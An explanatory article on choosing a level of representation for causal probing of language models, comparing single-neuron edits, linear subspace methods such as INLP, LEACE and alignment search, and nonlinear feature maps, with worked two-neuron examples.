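# Choosing a level of representation for causal probing: neurons, linear subspaces and nonlinear features

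## What causal probing is, and what a level of representation means

Causal probing tests whether a neural network uses a particular piece of information. The experimenter picks a property of the input, such as whether the subject of a sentence is singular or plural, changes the network's internal encoding of that property without changing the input, and checks whether the output changes. Most of this work is on language models. In an example from *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2024), a model refuses a user's request, and the cause could be an internal representation of toxicity or something that merely tends to accompany toxic text, such as the mention of a demographic group. A model that refuses because of toxicity itself is much more likely to behave well on untested requests.

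To edit an encoding, a researcher must first assume what form it takes. The network might encode the property in a single neuron, along a direction that runs through many neurons, or nonlinearly, so that no direction captures it. This assumption is the level of representation, and it determines what an edit can change.

### Activations and probes

A network computes its output in stages called layers. Each layer takes in a vector of numbers and computes another. The vector a layer computes for a given input is called an activation, and each coordinate of that vector is called a neuron. The language models discussed here compute a separate activation at every layer for each word or piece of a word.

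A probe is a classifier that takes a network's activation and predicts a property of the input. In the method that *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) describes, researchers run the network f on labelled sentences, store the activation at some layer for each sentence, and train a second model g to predict the label from the stored activation, while f stays fixed. *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (Davies and Khakzar, 2024) gives the example of a part-of-speech probe, which should return determiner, noun, verb, preposition, noun for "The cat meows for dinner".

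Researchers have based large claims on the accuracy of such classifiers. According to the pipeline hypothesis, BERT, a language model from 2018, handles surface features first, then syntax, then meaning, as a classical text-processing system does. The evidence for this is how probe accuracy varies from layer to layer.

Training g involves only the stored activations, not the task that f was performing, so a good score shows that g can extract the property, but not whether the later layers of f use it. Networks do encode properties that don't help with their task. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) built a synthetic dataset in which the property was random noise with respect to the task, and their probes still recovered it considerably above chance.

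A probe can even score well on a property that is absent. In *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022) probed for a feature that the activations did not contain. When the feature had no correlation with the network's main task, the probe scored about 50%, no better than guessing. The score rose with the correlation because the probe was predicting from the main-task feature instead. A flexible probe may also just memorise its training data. Belinkov reports that Hewitt and Liang compared accuracy on real labels with accuracy on random ones, and found that the gap tended to be large for linear probes and small for nonlinear ones.

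*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) recommends using probes only to generate hypotheses, which interventions must then confirm. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) does not count probing alone as mechanistic interpretability.

### Editing the number of a subject

*How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?* (Canby, Davies and colleagues, 2024) uses the example sentence "the boy with the keys [MASK] the door", where [MASK] stands for a hidden word that BERT has to fill in. BERT fills in "opens", which agrees with the singular subject "boy", as English grammar requires. A network that matched the verb to the nearest noun, the plural "keys", would fill in "open".

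BERT assigns the correct verb form a higher probability than the incorrect one in 98.62% of test sentences of this type. A probe on BERT's final layer at the masked position predicts the subject's number with 99.4% accuracy. These results alone don't show that BERT gets the verb right because it encodes the subject's number there, but an intervention can test this.

The experimenter chooses a layer, collects activations at the masked position for many sentences, and trains a probe to tell singular subjects from plural ones. The experimenter then runs BERT on the sentence about the boy up to the chosen layer, which yields an activation h. The probe is used to work out how h would have to change to encode a plural subject, and the edited activation replaces h. The remaining layers finish the forward pass (the computation from input to output) as usual. Finally, the experimenter compares the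 probabilities for the hidden word in the unedited run, P(verb | sentence), with those in the edited run, P(verb | sentence, do(number = plural)), where "do" marks a value that the experimenter has imposed.

If "open" becomes more likely than "opens" after the edit, then BERT's choice of verb depends on whatever the edit changed, which may include more than the number of the subject. If "opens" remains more likely, the result is also ambiguous. BERT may not use this encoding at this layer, or the edit may have missed the encoding that BERT does use, as we would expect if the edit were made at the wrong level.

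### Removing, replacing and swapping

Experimenters can change an encoding in several ways. Concept removal aims to leave no information about the property in the activation. Amnesic probing, which Elazar and colleagues introduced in 2021, removes all the information a linear classifier could use to predict the property and then measures how much worse the network performs. A counterfactual intervention instead aims to replace one value of the property with another, here singular with plural.

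The counterfactual version is easier to interpret because it corresponds to an actual sentence, the one with "boys" in place of "boy", and so gives a definite prediction about the verb. Canby and colleagues point out that removing grammatical number corresponds to no sentence, because English has no nouns without it. It is therefore hard to say what BERT should do with the resulting activation.

An interchange intervention takes the new value from a real run. The experimenter also runs BERT on "the boys with the keys [MASK] the door", then copies a chosen part of that activation into the run on the original sentence. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, uses edits of this type because they ensure that each component only takes values the network really produces. Noise or zeros do not guarantee this. Even with an interchange, the copied part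 and the rest of the original activation may still form a combination that no sentence would produce. Interchange methods also need training pairs that differ only in the target property. Canby and colleagues reserve the term "causal probing" for methods that work from a probe and can do without such pairs, but the logic of the experiment is the same, and the wider sense of the term is more useful for questions about levels.

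Any type of edit can fall short on completeness, which is how fully it changes the encoding of the targeted property, or on selectivity, which is how little it changes the encoding of other properties. (Hewitt and Liang use "selectivity" for something else, the gap between a probe's accuracy on real and random labels.) An edit that does nothing is perfectly selective but not at all complete. Replacing the whole activation with one from an unrelated sentence that has a plural subject could be complete, but it would also change the encoding of nearly all other properties.

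The experimenter needs a second classifier to measure either quantity. Many edits work by changing the activation until the first probe returns the desired answer, so that probe's output afterwards is poor evidence of what the edit did. Canby and colleagues train validation probes independently, on different sentences, and apply them before and after the edit. After a complete counterfactual edit to the sentence about the boy, the validation probe for the subject's number should give plural a probability of 1. After a complete removal, it should give singular and plural equal probability. After a selective edit, the validation probe for the number of "keys" should give the same output as before.

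### Three levels, with two neurons

*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) describes an edit at any of the three levels as mapping the activation into new coordinates, overwriting some of those coordinates, and mapping back. The paper calls these maps alignment maps, and the levels differ only in which ones they allow. A layer with two neurons, h₁ and h₂, is enough to show the difference.

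Suppose h₁ is positive for singular subjects and negative for plural ones, while h₂ encodes something else. Overwriting h₁ is then enough to change the encoded grammatical number. This is the neuron level, where an edit can change chosen coordinates of the activation without transforming them first, so the map is the identity.

Suppose instead that the network encodes the subject's number in the sum h₁ + h₂, positive for singular and negative for plural, and the number of "keys" in the difference h₁ − h₂. Let the activation for the sentence about the boy be (3, 1), with sum 4 and difference 2. A clean edit to plural should change the sum to −4 and keep the difference at 2, which gives (−1, −3), so both neurons have to change. Setting only h₁ to −5 would also make the sum −4, but it would change the difference from 2 to −6 and so reverse the encoding of "keys". Rotating the axes by 45 degrees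 solves this problem. The sum and the difference, each divided by √2, become the new coordinates, and overwriting one leaves the other unchanged. At the linear level, then, an edit can change chosen coordinates after a rotation. In a real layer with hundreds or thousands of neurons, the rotation is a large orthogonal matrix, and the chosen coordinates span a linear subspace.

Now suppose the network encodes number by whether h₁ and h₂ have the same sign. The activations (1, 1) and (−1, −1) mean singular; (1, −1) and (−1, 1) mean plural. No straight line separates the two classes, and rotating the coordinates doesn't help, because a rotation maps straight lines to straight lines. The product h₁h₂ does separate them, since it is 1 for singular and −1 for plural. A function that computes new coordinates, such as this product, from the old ones is called a feature map. At the nonlinear level,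 an edit may apply a nonlinear feature map and then change chosen coordinates of the result.

Feature maps can have a great many coordinates, and kernels are a way to avoid writing them out. A kernel is a similarity function of two activations that equals the inner product of their feature vectors. Ravfogel, Vargas and colleagues (2022), in *Kernelized Concept Erasure*, mention the degree-2 polynomial kernel, which for two neurons corresponds to six features. In its simplest form it scores the activations x and y as (x₁y₁ + x₂y₂ + 1)². Multiplying out the square shows that this is the inner product under the feature map

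Φ(h) = (h₁², h₂², √2·h₁h₂, √2·h₁, √2·h₂, 1).

The third coordinate is the product that separates singular from plural. A linear method that uses activations only through their inner products can replace those inner products with the kernel, and so work in these six coordinates without computing them. This saves little computation with six coordinates, but the Gaussian kernel corresponds to infinitely many, and using the kernel is then the only way to work in them.

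Mapping features back to an activation is harder. The activation (1, 1) has the features (1, 1, √2, √2, √2, 1). To change singular to plural and nothing else, an experimenter would flip the third feature to −√2. But no activation has the resulting features, because h₁ and h₂ would both have to be 1 while their product was −1. An activation whose features equal a given point is called a pre-image of that point. Here none exists, and under other feature maps there may be several. For example, if Φ kept only its first three coordinates, (1, −1) and (−1, 1) would have identical features. The rest of the network takes activations as input, not features, so an experimenter without a pre-image has to use an approximation. Sutter and colleagues avoid the problem by using only invertible maps, in their case reversible neural networks. A two-neuron map of that kind sends (h₁, h₂) to (h₁, h₁h₂), which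 can be undone whenever h₁ is not zero. Flipping the second coordinate then changes the activation from (1, 1) to (1, −1), which is plural.

Researchers sometimes draw the line between linear and nonlinear in different places. Engels and colleagues found that language models arrange the days of the week in a circle. Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues list this under nonlinear representations, whereas *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) cites the same line of work for multidimensional linear features. If levels are defined by what an edit may change, the linear level is enough for this circle, because the circle lies in a plane and an edit that overwrites both coordinates of the plane can turn any day into any other.

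### The claim that levels do not mix

In August 2024 Davies and Khakzar argued that an experimenter has to fix the level before probing begins, by choosing the probe, since a linear probe can detect only what the network encodes linearly. Most intervention methods work at only one level, usually the linear one, though there is some work on kernels. They conclude that the techniques and findings of one level "cannot be directly adapted or compared" to those of another. The exception they name is a group of methods that use gradients to alter an activation until a probe changes its answer. These methods work with any differentiable probe, at whatever level it assumes, but offer weaker guarantees against damaging other properties.

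The sentence makes two claims, and one could be true while the other is false. Whether a method can be adapted depends on how it works. To find out, one tries a procedure designed for one level at another and checks whether it still changes the target property and spares the rest. The two-neuron cases show that being able to run an edit is not enough, since an experimenter can overwrite h₁ whatever the true encoding is, and in the second case doing so also damages "keys".

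Two methods that work in entirely different ways might still yield comparable results, provided that they target the same property in the same network and the evaluation measure favours neither. Canby, Davies and colleagues say that their validation probes permit the "first direct comparisons" of linear and nonlinear interventions, which is hard to reconcile with a flat statement that such comparison is impossible. Conversely, a method may adapt easily to a new level of representation and still produce results there that can't be compared with the old ones. The same drop in accuracy can come from a precise edit or from collateral damage, so showing that a method works at a new level doesn't show that its results are comparable across levels, and each needs its own test.

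## The case for intervening on single neurons

In the two-neuron layer where the sum encoded the subject's number, overwriting h₁ alone also damaged the encoding of "keys". There is still a case for working with neurons, because in some layers the architecture sets them apart from all other directions. A layer also has a fixed list of neurons, so an experimenter can search them without training anything and state exactly what an edit changed.

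### Why neurons might be special

BERT and nearly all current language models are transformers, which alternate between two kinds of block. Attention blocks move information between words, and MLP blocks process each word's vector separately. In its simplest form, an MLP block multiplies the vector by a matrix, applies a nonlinear function to each coordinate of the result, and multiplies by a second matrix. Each block adds its output to a running total called the residual stream.

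Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, explain why the nonlinear function matters. If only linear maps write and read a vector, we could multiply the vector by any invertible matrix M and absorb M⁻¹ into the next layer's weights without changing the network's outputs. The coordinates would then mean something different, so we have no reason to expect the original ones to be meaningful.

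The result of applying a nonlinear function to each coordinate depends on the choice of axes. For example, ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, turns (1, −1) into (1, 0). If we first rotate the axes by 45 degrees, (1, −1) becomes (√2, 0), which ReLU leaves unchanged, and rotating back gives (1, −1). Elhage and colleagues call the axes on which such a function acts a privileged basis. The privileged basis hypothesis is that networks tend to align properties with these axes, though nothing forces them to.

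MLP activations, taken just after the nonlinear function, have a privileged basis. The residual stream doesn't, at least on this argument. Elhage and colleagues mostly reserve the word "neuron" for coordinates of activations that have a privileged basis. If the word instead covers any coordinate of any activation, the argument supports intervening on neurons in the MLP activations but not on those in the residual stream.

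In *The Spotlight Resonance Method*, Bird (2025) tested whether activation functions cause a network's activations to align with particular directions. He trained small autoencoders, networks that compress an image and reconstruct it, with activation functions that act along directions other than the usual coordinate axes. After training, the compressed activations clustered around the new directions rather than the coordinate axes. Bird put no activation function directly before the layer he measured, so the clustering had to come from the learned weights. This is good evidence that activation functions cause the alignment, but only in small image networks, and clustered activations don't prove that single neurons encode recognisable properties.

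The evidence from language models is less direct. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023) reports that individual neurons predict features of text better than random linear combinations of neurons. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) looked for the neurons behind subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B. They needed about 100 times fewer when choosing from the MLP activations than from the MLP outputs, where the second matrix has already mixed the coordinates. They suggest this is because the activations have a privileged basis.

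### Four ways to edit a neuron

The simplest search edits each neuron in turn and records how much the output changes. Mueller and colleagues define the score of a neuron z on an input x as its indirect effect:

IE = m(x | z = z₁) − m(x | do(z = z₂)).

Here m is a measure of the output, such as the score for "opens" minus the score for "open", z₁ is the neuron's normal value, and z₂ is the value the experimenter imposes. The search requires no probe and no prior theory of how the network does the task. Directions are harder to search because there are infinitely many, and the coefficients that define one are not part of the network.

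Experimenters choose z₂ in four main ways:

- Zero ablation sets the neuron to 0.
- Mean ablation sets it to its average over many inputs.
- Clamping holds it at a chosen value, often a multiple of its normal one.
- Patching copies its value from a run on another input, and so is an interchange intervention on a single neuron.

The choice of intervention can reverse the conclusion. In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Yavuz (2026) gave a small model, Qwen3-0.6B, questions about capital cities with two possible answers. Zeroing 12 selected neurons reduced the model's preference for the correct answer by 27%, while zeroing 12 random neurons barely changed it, which suggests that the selected neurons matter for knowing capitals. But replacing their values with values from questions about other capitals had almost no effect, nor did mean ablation, because these neurons have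 nearly the same value on every question. The model's preference depends on that constant signal, but there is no sign that the signal carries information about which city is the capital.

A neuron may also rarely take the value zero, so *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) uses values from a second run instead. Random neurons are also a weak comparison if the selected ones are unusually active. *Concentrated Causal Influence, Distributed Diagnostic Information* (2026), a study of models that judge cognitive impairment from speech, therefore adds comparison sets with similar activity. Even a well-matched comparison set wouldn't have exposed the problem in Yavuz's experiment, which patching revealed by changing only what differed between questions.

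Clamping shows how the output varies with the neuron's value. Arora and colleagues asked Llama 3.1 8B Instruct 50 questions of the form "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" They multiplied the value of one neuron in layer 23 by factors from 0 to 2. For most of the questions, this could change the top answer from the capital to the state, such as from Austin to Texas.

### Ranking neurons for a property

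Llama 3.1 8B has about 459,000 MLP neurons, and an exact search takes at least one run per neuron for every input. Gradients give a cheaper estimate. For small changes, the indirect effect is approximately

IE ≈ (z₁ − z₂) · ∂m/∂z,

and one backward pass through the network yields the derivative for every neuron at once. The estimate gets worse as the edit gets larger, so careful experimenters use it to pick candidates and then measure the real effect. Yavuz did this with the top 300 in a second experiment.

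An older approach ranks neurons by their usefulness to a probe. Antverg and Belinkov (2021), in *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models*, tested whether the neurons that help a probe most are also the ones that the network uses. The question is still relevant, though the models are now old. They compared three rankings of neurons, using 768-dimensional activations from layers 2, 7 and 12 of multilingual BERT. LINEAR ranks neurons by the size of their weights in a linear probe. GAUSSIAN repeatedly adds the neuron that most improves a probe that assumes normally distributed values. PROBELESS uses no probe, and ranks neurons by how far their average values differ between classes such as past and present tense.

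Antverg and Belinkov first trained probes on only the top-ranked neurons, in 156 combinations of language, property and layer. The PROBELESS ranking usually gave lower accuracy than the other two rankings. But in about half of the combinations, one type of probe did better with a random or reversed ranking than the other type did with its best ranking. Probe accuracy was therefore a poor measure of a ranking's quality.

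They then tested interventions in English, Spanish and French. Zero ablation had very little effect. In most cases they could zero about 400 of the 768 neurons in layer 2 without changing the output, and the errors that appeared when they zeroed more were mostly common words or punctuation. So they instead shifted each selected neuron from its average for one value of the property towards its average for the other, with larger steps for higher-ranked neurons. An edit succeeded if the predicted word changed in the target property but kept its dictionary form, as when "makes" becomes "made". For Spanish gender in layer 2, shifting the top 50 PROBELESS neurons succeeded for 37% of predictions, while zeroing the same 50 succeeded for none.

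The table gives success rates for layer 12, with the number of neurons shifted by the point where adding more stopped helping.

| Property | LINEAR | GAUSSIAN | PROBELESS |
|---|---|---|---|
| English tense | 51% (60) | 41% (120) | 46% (30) |
| Spanish number | 23% (150) | 16% (140) | 40% (80) |
| Spanish gender | 26% (130) | 16% (110) | 35% (60) |

Antverg and Belinkov conclude that PROBELESS is better at finding neurons the model uses, but their comparison somewhat favors it. PROBELESS ranks neurons by the same difference in averages that determines the size of the shift, so it selects the neurons that the edit will move furthest. This could explain some of its lead, and perhaps some of LINEAR's lead over GAUSSIAN, since the neurons LINEAR selects overlap most with those PROBELESS selects. Still, GAUSSIAN often had the most accurate probe and did worst in this comparison, so probe accuracy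 is not a reliable way to choose which neurons to edit.

The failure of zero ablation is limited evidence about MLP neurons, because Antverg and Belinkov edited the vectors that BERT passes from one layer to the next. The privileged basis argument gives little reason to expect features to align with individual neurons in those vectors.

### Polysemantic neurons and spread-out properties

Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things. Mueller and colleagues imagine one that responds to capitalised words, animal names and one-digit numbers. Zeroing it to study animal names would also remove its responses to capitalised words and numbers, even though the edit targets only one neuron.

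Elhage and colleagues explain polysemantic neurons by superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons. A space with n dimensions has room for only n exactly perpendicular directions, but the number of nearly perpendicular ones grows exponentially with n. A network can therefore give each feature its own direction, with some interference between features that does little harm if they rarely occur together. In one of their toy models, five features shared two dimensions. When the features occurred often, the model represented the two most important along perpendicular directions and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 90% of the time, the model represented all five, arranged as a pentagon. Five directions can't all line up with two axes, so even a privileged basis can't give each of these features its own neuron.

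The opposite problem is that one property may be spread over many neurons, so editing one of them is incomplete. If the neurons are redundant, testing them one at a time can miss them all. Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, found six neurons in Llama 3.1 8B that make words beginning with a vowel more likely after "an". Removing any one of the six does almost no damage, but removing all six substantially changes most predictions.

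Researchers can also edit sets of neurons, but n neurons have 2ⁿ subsets. Twelve neurons have 4,096 subsets, which is few enough to test, while the 768 coordinates in a BERT layer have about 10²³¹. Davies and Khakzar add that there is no generally accepted way to choose which neurons to study, and no bound on the chance of missing the important ones.

### Small sets in current models

Gradient rankings avoid most of this search, and recent experiments suggest they work well enough to be useful. Arora and colleagues used 300 pairs of agreement sentences to rank MLP neurons, then tested them on 40 new pairs. When they left about 200 neurons intact and mean-ablated the rest, Llama 3.1 8B kept nearly all of its preference for the correct verb form. When they ablated those 200 instead, the preference nearly disappeared. Sparse autoencoders, separately trained networks that re-express activations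 in a larger set of directions, needed about as many units.

Shilov and colleagues searched for groups of influential neurons without choosing a task beforehand. They ran Llama 3.1 8B on ten million text prompts, used gradients to find the most influential neurons for each, and grouped neurons that appeared together more often than chance would predict. They then zeroed each group, and separately zeroed everything else in the same layers. They measured the effect as the KL divergence between the model's next-word probabilities before and after the edit, which is 0 if nothing changes. Zeroing the six "an" neurons gave a median divergence of 4.99. When they instead kept those six, plus four neurons that are influential on a large share of all prompts, and zeroed the other 86,000 or so in the six layers, the divergence was only 0.053.

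Another group, of nine neurons, detects the plural ending "-s". After "Finally, some NGOs", the model's top prediction is "are". Removing the nine neurons changes the prediction to "leaders", as if "NGOs" were singular and modified the next noun. This experiment resembles the one on BERT and "the boy with the keys", but it doesn't use a probe.

Shilov and colleagues use zero ablation throughout, which can't rule out that their groups only supply a constant signal, like the neurons in Yavuz's capital questions. This is less of a concern for the "an" group, because 99.7% of the 20,339 prompts on which the full group passed every test end in "an", so its contribution depends on the text. Patching in values from prompts that end in "a" would test this more directly.

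Different sets of neurons can also produce the same effect. In Yavuz's second experiment, three small models answered two-step questions, such as a riddle about *The Lion King* whose intermediate answer is Simba and whose final answer is Scar. For each question, Yavuz patched 12 neurons with values from a simpler question whose answer was the intermediate one. This made the models prefer the intermediate answer in 28 of 32 cases. He then tested all 4,096 subsets of the 12 neurons. In 17 of those 28 cases, two subsets with no neuron in common could each flip the preference. Patching the same neurons with values from an unrelated two-step question also weakened the correct answer considerably, so part of the effect came from disruption rather than from transferring the intermediate answer.

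It would therefore be wrong to call the 12 neurons the place where the model stores the intermediate answer. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that an ablation supports claims about its effect on the tested prompts, but not the claim that the behaviour has a unique location. Finding several sets of neurons that work is a problem for an experimenter who wants to know where the network encodes a property, but not for one who only wants to change the output.

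It is also unclear how much of a model's behaviour small sets of neurons can account for. Shilov and colleagues used groups of up to 128 neurons and could explain the contribution of at least one layer on 10.3% of new prompts, and of at least twelve layers on 3.3%. They think their search missed some groups, but also that some computations may not depend on small sets of neurons.

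## The case for intervening on linear directions and subspaces

A direction is a weighted combination of neurons. A single neuron is the special case in which one weight is 1 and the others are 0, but directions also let an experimenter edit properties that the network spreads over a whole layer. The experimenter does not have to search through the 2ⁿ subsets of n neurons, because fitting a linear classifier, or sometimes just applying a formula, gives the direction. But this approach assumes that the network encodes the property in a linear direction or subspace. The claim that networks generally do so is the linear representation hypothesis.

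### Why most methods are linear

One of the two arguments for linear probes that Davies and Khakzar report concerns the last layer. A language model's final step multiplies the last activation h by a matrix with one row w per word. Ignoring constant terms, the model therefore gives "opens" a higher probability than "open" exactly when (w_opens − w_open) · h is positive. For the model's predictions to be correct, the earlier layers must have put the sentences that need "opens" on one side of a flat boundary. This argument is much weaker for earlier layers, because nonlinear steps follow them.

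The other argument is that simple probes are less prone to memorising their training data.

Linear edits are also easier to analyse, because some have exact formulas and we can prove what they remove. *LEACE* (2023), which introduced the formula described below, conjectures that no comparable method exists for nonlinear classifiers in general. In the worst case, a network could encode a property cryptographically, and erasing it would probably be at least as hard as decoding it.

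### Erasing a property with a projection

Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, introduced iterative nullspace projection (INLP). The experimenter trains a linear classifier with weight matrix C to predict the property. The classifier uses an activation h only through the product Ch, so it learns nothing from the nullspace of C, which is the set of vectors that C maps to zero. Projecting every activation onto the nullspace makes the classifier useless. If the classifier has a single weight vector w of length 1, the projection is

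P = I − wwᵀ.

After one projection, other directions usually still predict the property, so the experimenter trains a new linear classifier on the projected activations, projects again, and repeats until no linear classifier beats guessing the most common label. The successive classifiers are orthogonal, so the product of the projections is itself a projection. For a property with two values, each round removes one dimension. The method needs linear classifiers because a nonlinear classifier has no single matrix whose nullspace we could project onto.

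Ravfogel and colleagues tested INLP on GloVe word vectors. At first, a linear classifier could tell male-biased words from female-biased ones with 100% accuracy. After 35 rounds, its accuracy was 49.3%, but a small nonlinear network still reached 85.0%.

INLP picks its directions one at a time. RLACE, from *Linear Adversarial Concept Erasure* (2022), fixes the number of dimensions k in advance and looks for the best projection of that size. Ravfogel and colleagues, in *Kernelized Concept Erasure*, write the problem as a game:

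min over θ, max over P of Σₙ ℓ(yₙ, θᵀPxₙ).

Here xₙ is an activation, yₙ its label and ℓ the classifier's loss. The classifier θ is trained to minimise the loss, and the projection P, which removes k dimensions, is chosen to maximise it. This optimisation is hard because the set of such projections isn't convex (the average of two projections is usually not a projection). RLACE therefore searches a larger, convex set, alternating gradient steps on θ and P, and converts the result into a true projection at the end. INLP also alternates between fitting a classifier and removing the directions the classifier uses, but it never revises a removed direction, whereas RLACE keeps adjusting P as θ changes.

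*LEACE* replaces the game with a formula. It relies on the theorem that no linear classifier can beat a constant guess at a property if and only if the average activation is the same for every value of the property. The "if" direction has a short proof. A linear classifier's average output on singular subjects equals its output at their average activation, and the same holds for plural subjects. If the two average activations are equal, the average outputs are too. By Jensen's inequality, the average of a convex loss over each group is at least the loss at the average output, so the classifier can do no better than if it always gave that output.

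The experimenter thus only has to make the averages equal, and LEACE does so with the smallest possible mean squared change to the activations:

r(x) = x − W⁺QW(x − μ).

In this formula, μ is the mean activation. W is a whitening matrix, which rescales the activations so that they vary equally in all directions, and W⁺ undoes the rescaling. Q projects onto the directions in which the whitened activations covary with the label. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) notes that a property with two values has at most one such direction.

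A cruder edit that projects out the difference between the two averages also satisfies the theorem. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) found that one such projection hid gender about as well as 35 rounds of INLP and disturbed the remaining vectors less.

### What perfect linear erasure leaves behind

The two-neuron layer shows how much this guarantee covers. Let the sum h₁ + h₂, which encodes the subject's number, be 4 for singular subjects and −4 for plural ones. Let the difference h₁ − h₂, which encodes the number of the second noun ("keys"), be −2 for singular and 2 for plural. Suppose also that half the subjects are singular, and that the two nouns agree in number in 75% of the sentences used to fit the edit. Applying the LEACE formula to remove the subject's number gives these values:

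| Subject | Second noun | Share of sentences | Sum and difference before | Sum and difference after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| singular | singular | 37.5% | 4, −2 | 0, −1 |
| singular | plural | 12.5% | 4, 2 | 0, 3 |
| plural | plural | 37.5% | −4, 2 | 0, 1 |
| plural | singular | 12.5% | −4, −2 | 0, −3 |

The edit sets the sum to 0, as intended, but it also has to change the difference, which encodes the second noun. Otherwise, a linear classifier could still use the second noun to predict the subject. Complete linear erasure of one property therefore requires changing the encoding of any other property that is linearly encoded and correlated with it in the data.

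The subject's number also remains fully recoverable, since differences of −1 and 3 mean singular, while 1 and −3 mean plural. No linear classifier can separate the two perfectly, but a nonlinear one can, and so could the nonlinear layers that follow.

Even a linear rule does better than chance here, since guessing "singular" whenever the difference is negative is right 75% of the time. The theorem allows this because it covers convex losses, such as the cross-entropy used to train most classifiers, but not the accuracy of an arbitrary cut-off. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* similarly points out that a linear score can be informative as measured by AUROC, which measures how well a score ranks examples, even when the averages are equal.

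INLP would do more damage. Its first classifier, a support vector machine, would use the sum, and INLP would project it out. The second would use the difference, which predicts the subject's number with 75% accuracy, and INLP would remove that too. The two projections would erase everything in this layer, including the encoding of "keys".

According to *LEACE*, Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022) showed by proof and experiment that INLP needlessly damages useful parts of the activation that are orthogonal to the target property. As in their experiment on absent features, a probe may rely on a correlated feature, and projecting out what the probe learned then removes that feature.

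In the two-neuron layer, balancing the sentences so that the nouns agree in exactly half of them solves the problem. LEACE then changes only the sum, and INLP stops after one round. But with real text, an experimenter can balance only the properties they have thought of and labelled.

*LEACE* compared its method with INLP by removing part-of-speech information from BERT. LEACE removed 17 of the 768 dimensions. Twenty rounds of INLP removed 360, and a linear classifier still did better than guessing the most common label. The two methods also led to different conclusions about where BERT uses parts of speech. INLP harmed word prediction most at layer 6, while LEACE had only mild effects until layer 8 and its largest effect at layer 11. The LEACE result is more credible, because deleting nearly half the dimensions could harm prediction for reasons unrelated to parts of speech.

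### Moving an activation to the other side

Erasure leaves an activation that corresponds to no sentence. AlterRep instead uses INLP's classifiers for a counterfactual intervention. Let w₁, …, wₙ be their weight vectors, scaled to length 1 and pointing towards "singular", and let P be INLP's final projection. Any activation splits into two parts:

h = Ph + Σᵢ (wᵢ · h)wᵢ.

INLP discards the sum. To encode a plural subject, AlterRep keeps the size of each term and makes its sign negative:

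h′ = Ph − α Σᵢ |wᵢ · h|wᵢ.

The constant α sets how far the edit goes. In the two-neuron layer with balanced sentences, the only weight vector is (1, 1)/√2, and AlterRep with α = 1 turns (3, 1) into (−1, −3). This is the clean edit, which reverses the sign of the sum and leaves the difference unchanged.

AlterRep reflects the activation across flat boundaries, so it needs a linear classifier, as INLP does. It also uses any bad directions that INLP finds. With the unbalanced sentences, INLP's second direction would be the difference. An edit meant to turn "boy" into "boys" in "the boy with the key" would then make "key" plural too.

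Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, do without a probe. Their method, distributed alignment search, starts from a hypothesis about the algorithm that the network follows. It then looks for a subspace where swapping values between two runs changes the output as the algorithm predicts. If h_base is the activation to be edited and h_source comes from the other run, the edited activation is

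h′ = R⁻¹[(I − D)R·h_base + D·R·h_source].

R rotates the activation, D keeps some of the rotated coordinates and sets the rest to zero, and R⁻¹ rotates back. Gradient descent adjusts R, with the network's weights fixed, to bring the network's outputs after the swap closer to the algorithm's. The method is linear because R has to be a rotation. The formula would also work with a nonlinear invertible map, but Geiger and colleagues note that this is harder to implement efficiently.

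They illustrate the method with a small network that computes "and". It takes two inputs, 1 for true and 0 for false, rotates them by 20 degrees to get h₁ and h₂, and answers "true" if h₁ + h₂ − 1.8 is positive. For the input (0, 1), the hidden values are (−0.34, 0.94). Suppose we try to change the first input's encoded value to true by copying h₁ from a run on (1, 1), where it is 0.60. The total is then 0.60 + 0.94 − 1.8 = −0.26, so the network still answers "false", although the algorithm predicts "true". If we undo the rotation before swapping, the total is 0.08 and the network answers "true". Swapping neurons would have led us to reject a correct hypothesis.

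In a larger test, a network received two pairs of objects and had to determine whether the objects matched in both pairs or in neither. The hypothesised algorithm checks each pair separately and then compares the results. In the first layer of a 16-neuron network, alignment search reached an interchange intervention accuracy of 100%, meaning every swap had the predicted effect. A search over groups of neighbouring neurons reached at most 60%. On a task about whether one sentence implies another, alignment search also reached 100% in BERT, using 256 dimensions for each of two variables. The closest match using whole neurons reached 51%.

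These figures somewhat favour alignment search, because Geiger and colleagues measured accuracy on the data they used to fit the rotation. A rotation in 16 dimensions has 120 free parameters, and one in 768 dimensions has nearly 300,000. With enough hidden neurons, the method could partly control even an untrained network's output, and it may find spurious subspaces in trained networks.

A perfect score doesn't show what a subspace encodes. In BERT, one of the two variables was the relation between two words, such as whether "taxi" implies "car". Geiger and colleagues could split the subspace for this relation almost perfectly into one part for each word, so BERT had stored the two words there rather than their relation.

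### Sparse autoencoders

INLP, RLACE, LEACE and AlterRep need labels for the property, and alignment search needs a hypothesised algorithm. Sparse autoencoders need neither. They compute

f(x) = σ(W_enc·x + b_enc) and x̂ = W_dec·f(x) + b_dec.

The encoder turns an activation x into a longer list of numbers f(x), called latents, and the decoder reconstructs the activation as x̂. Training penalises reconstruction error and the use of many latents at once, so only a few are active on any input. Someone then has to work out what each latent means, usually by looking at the texts that activate it most.

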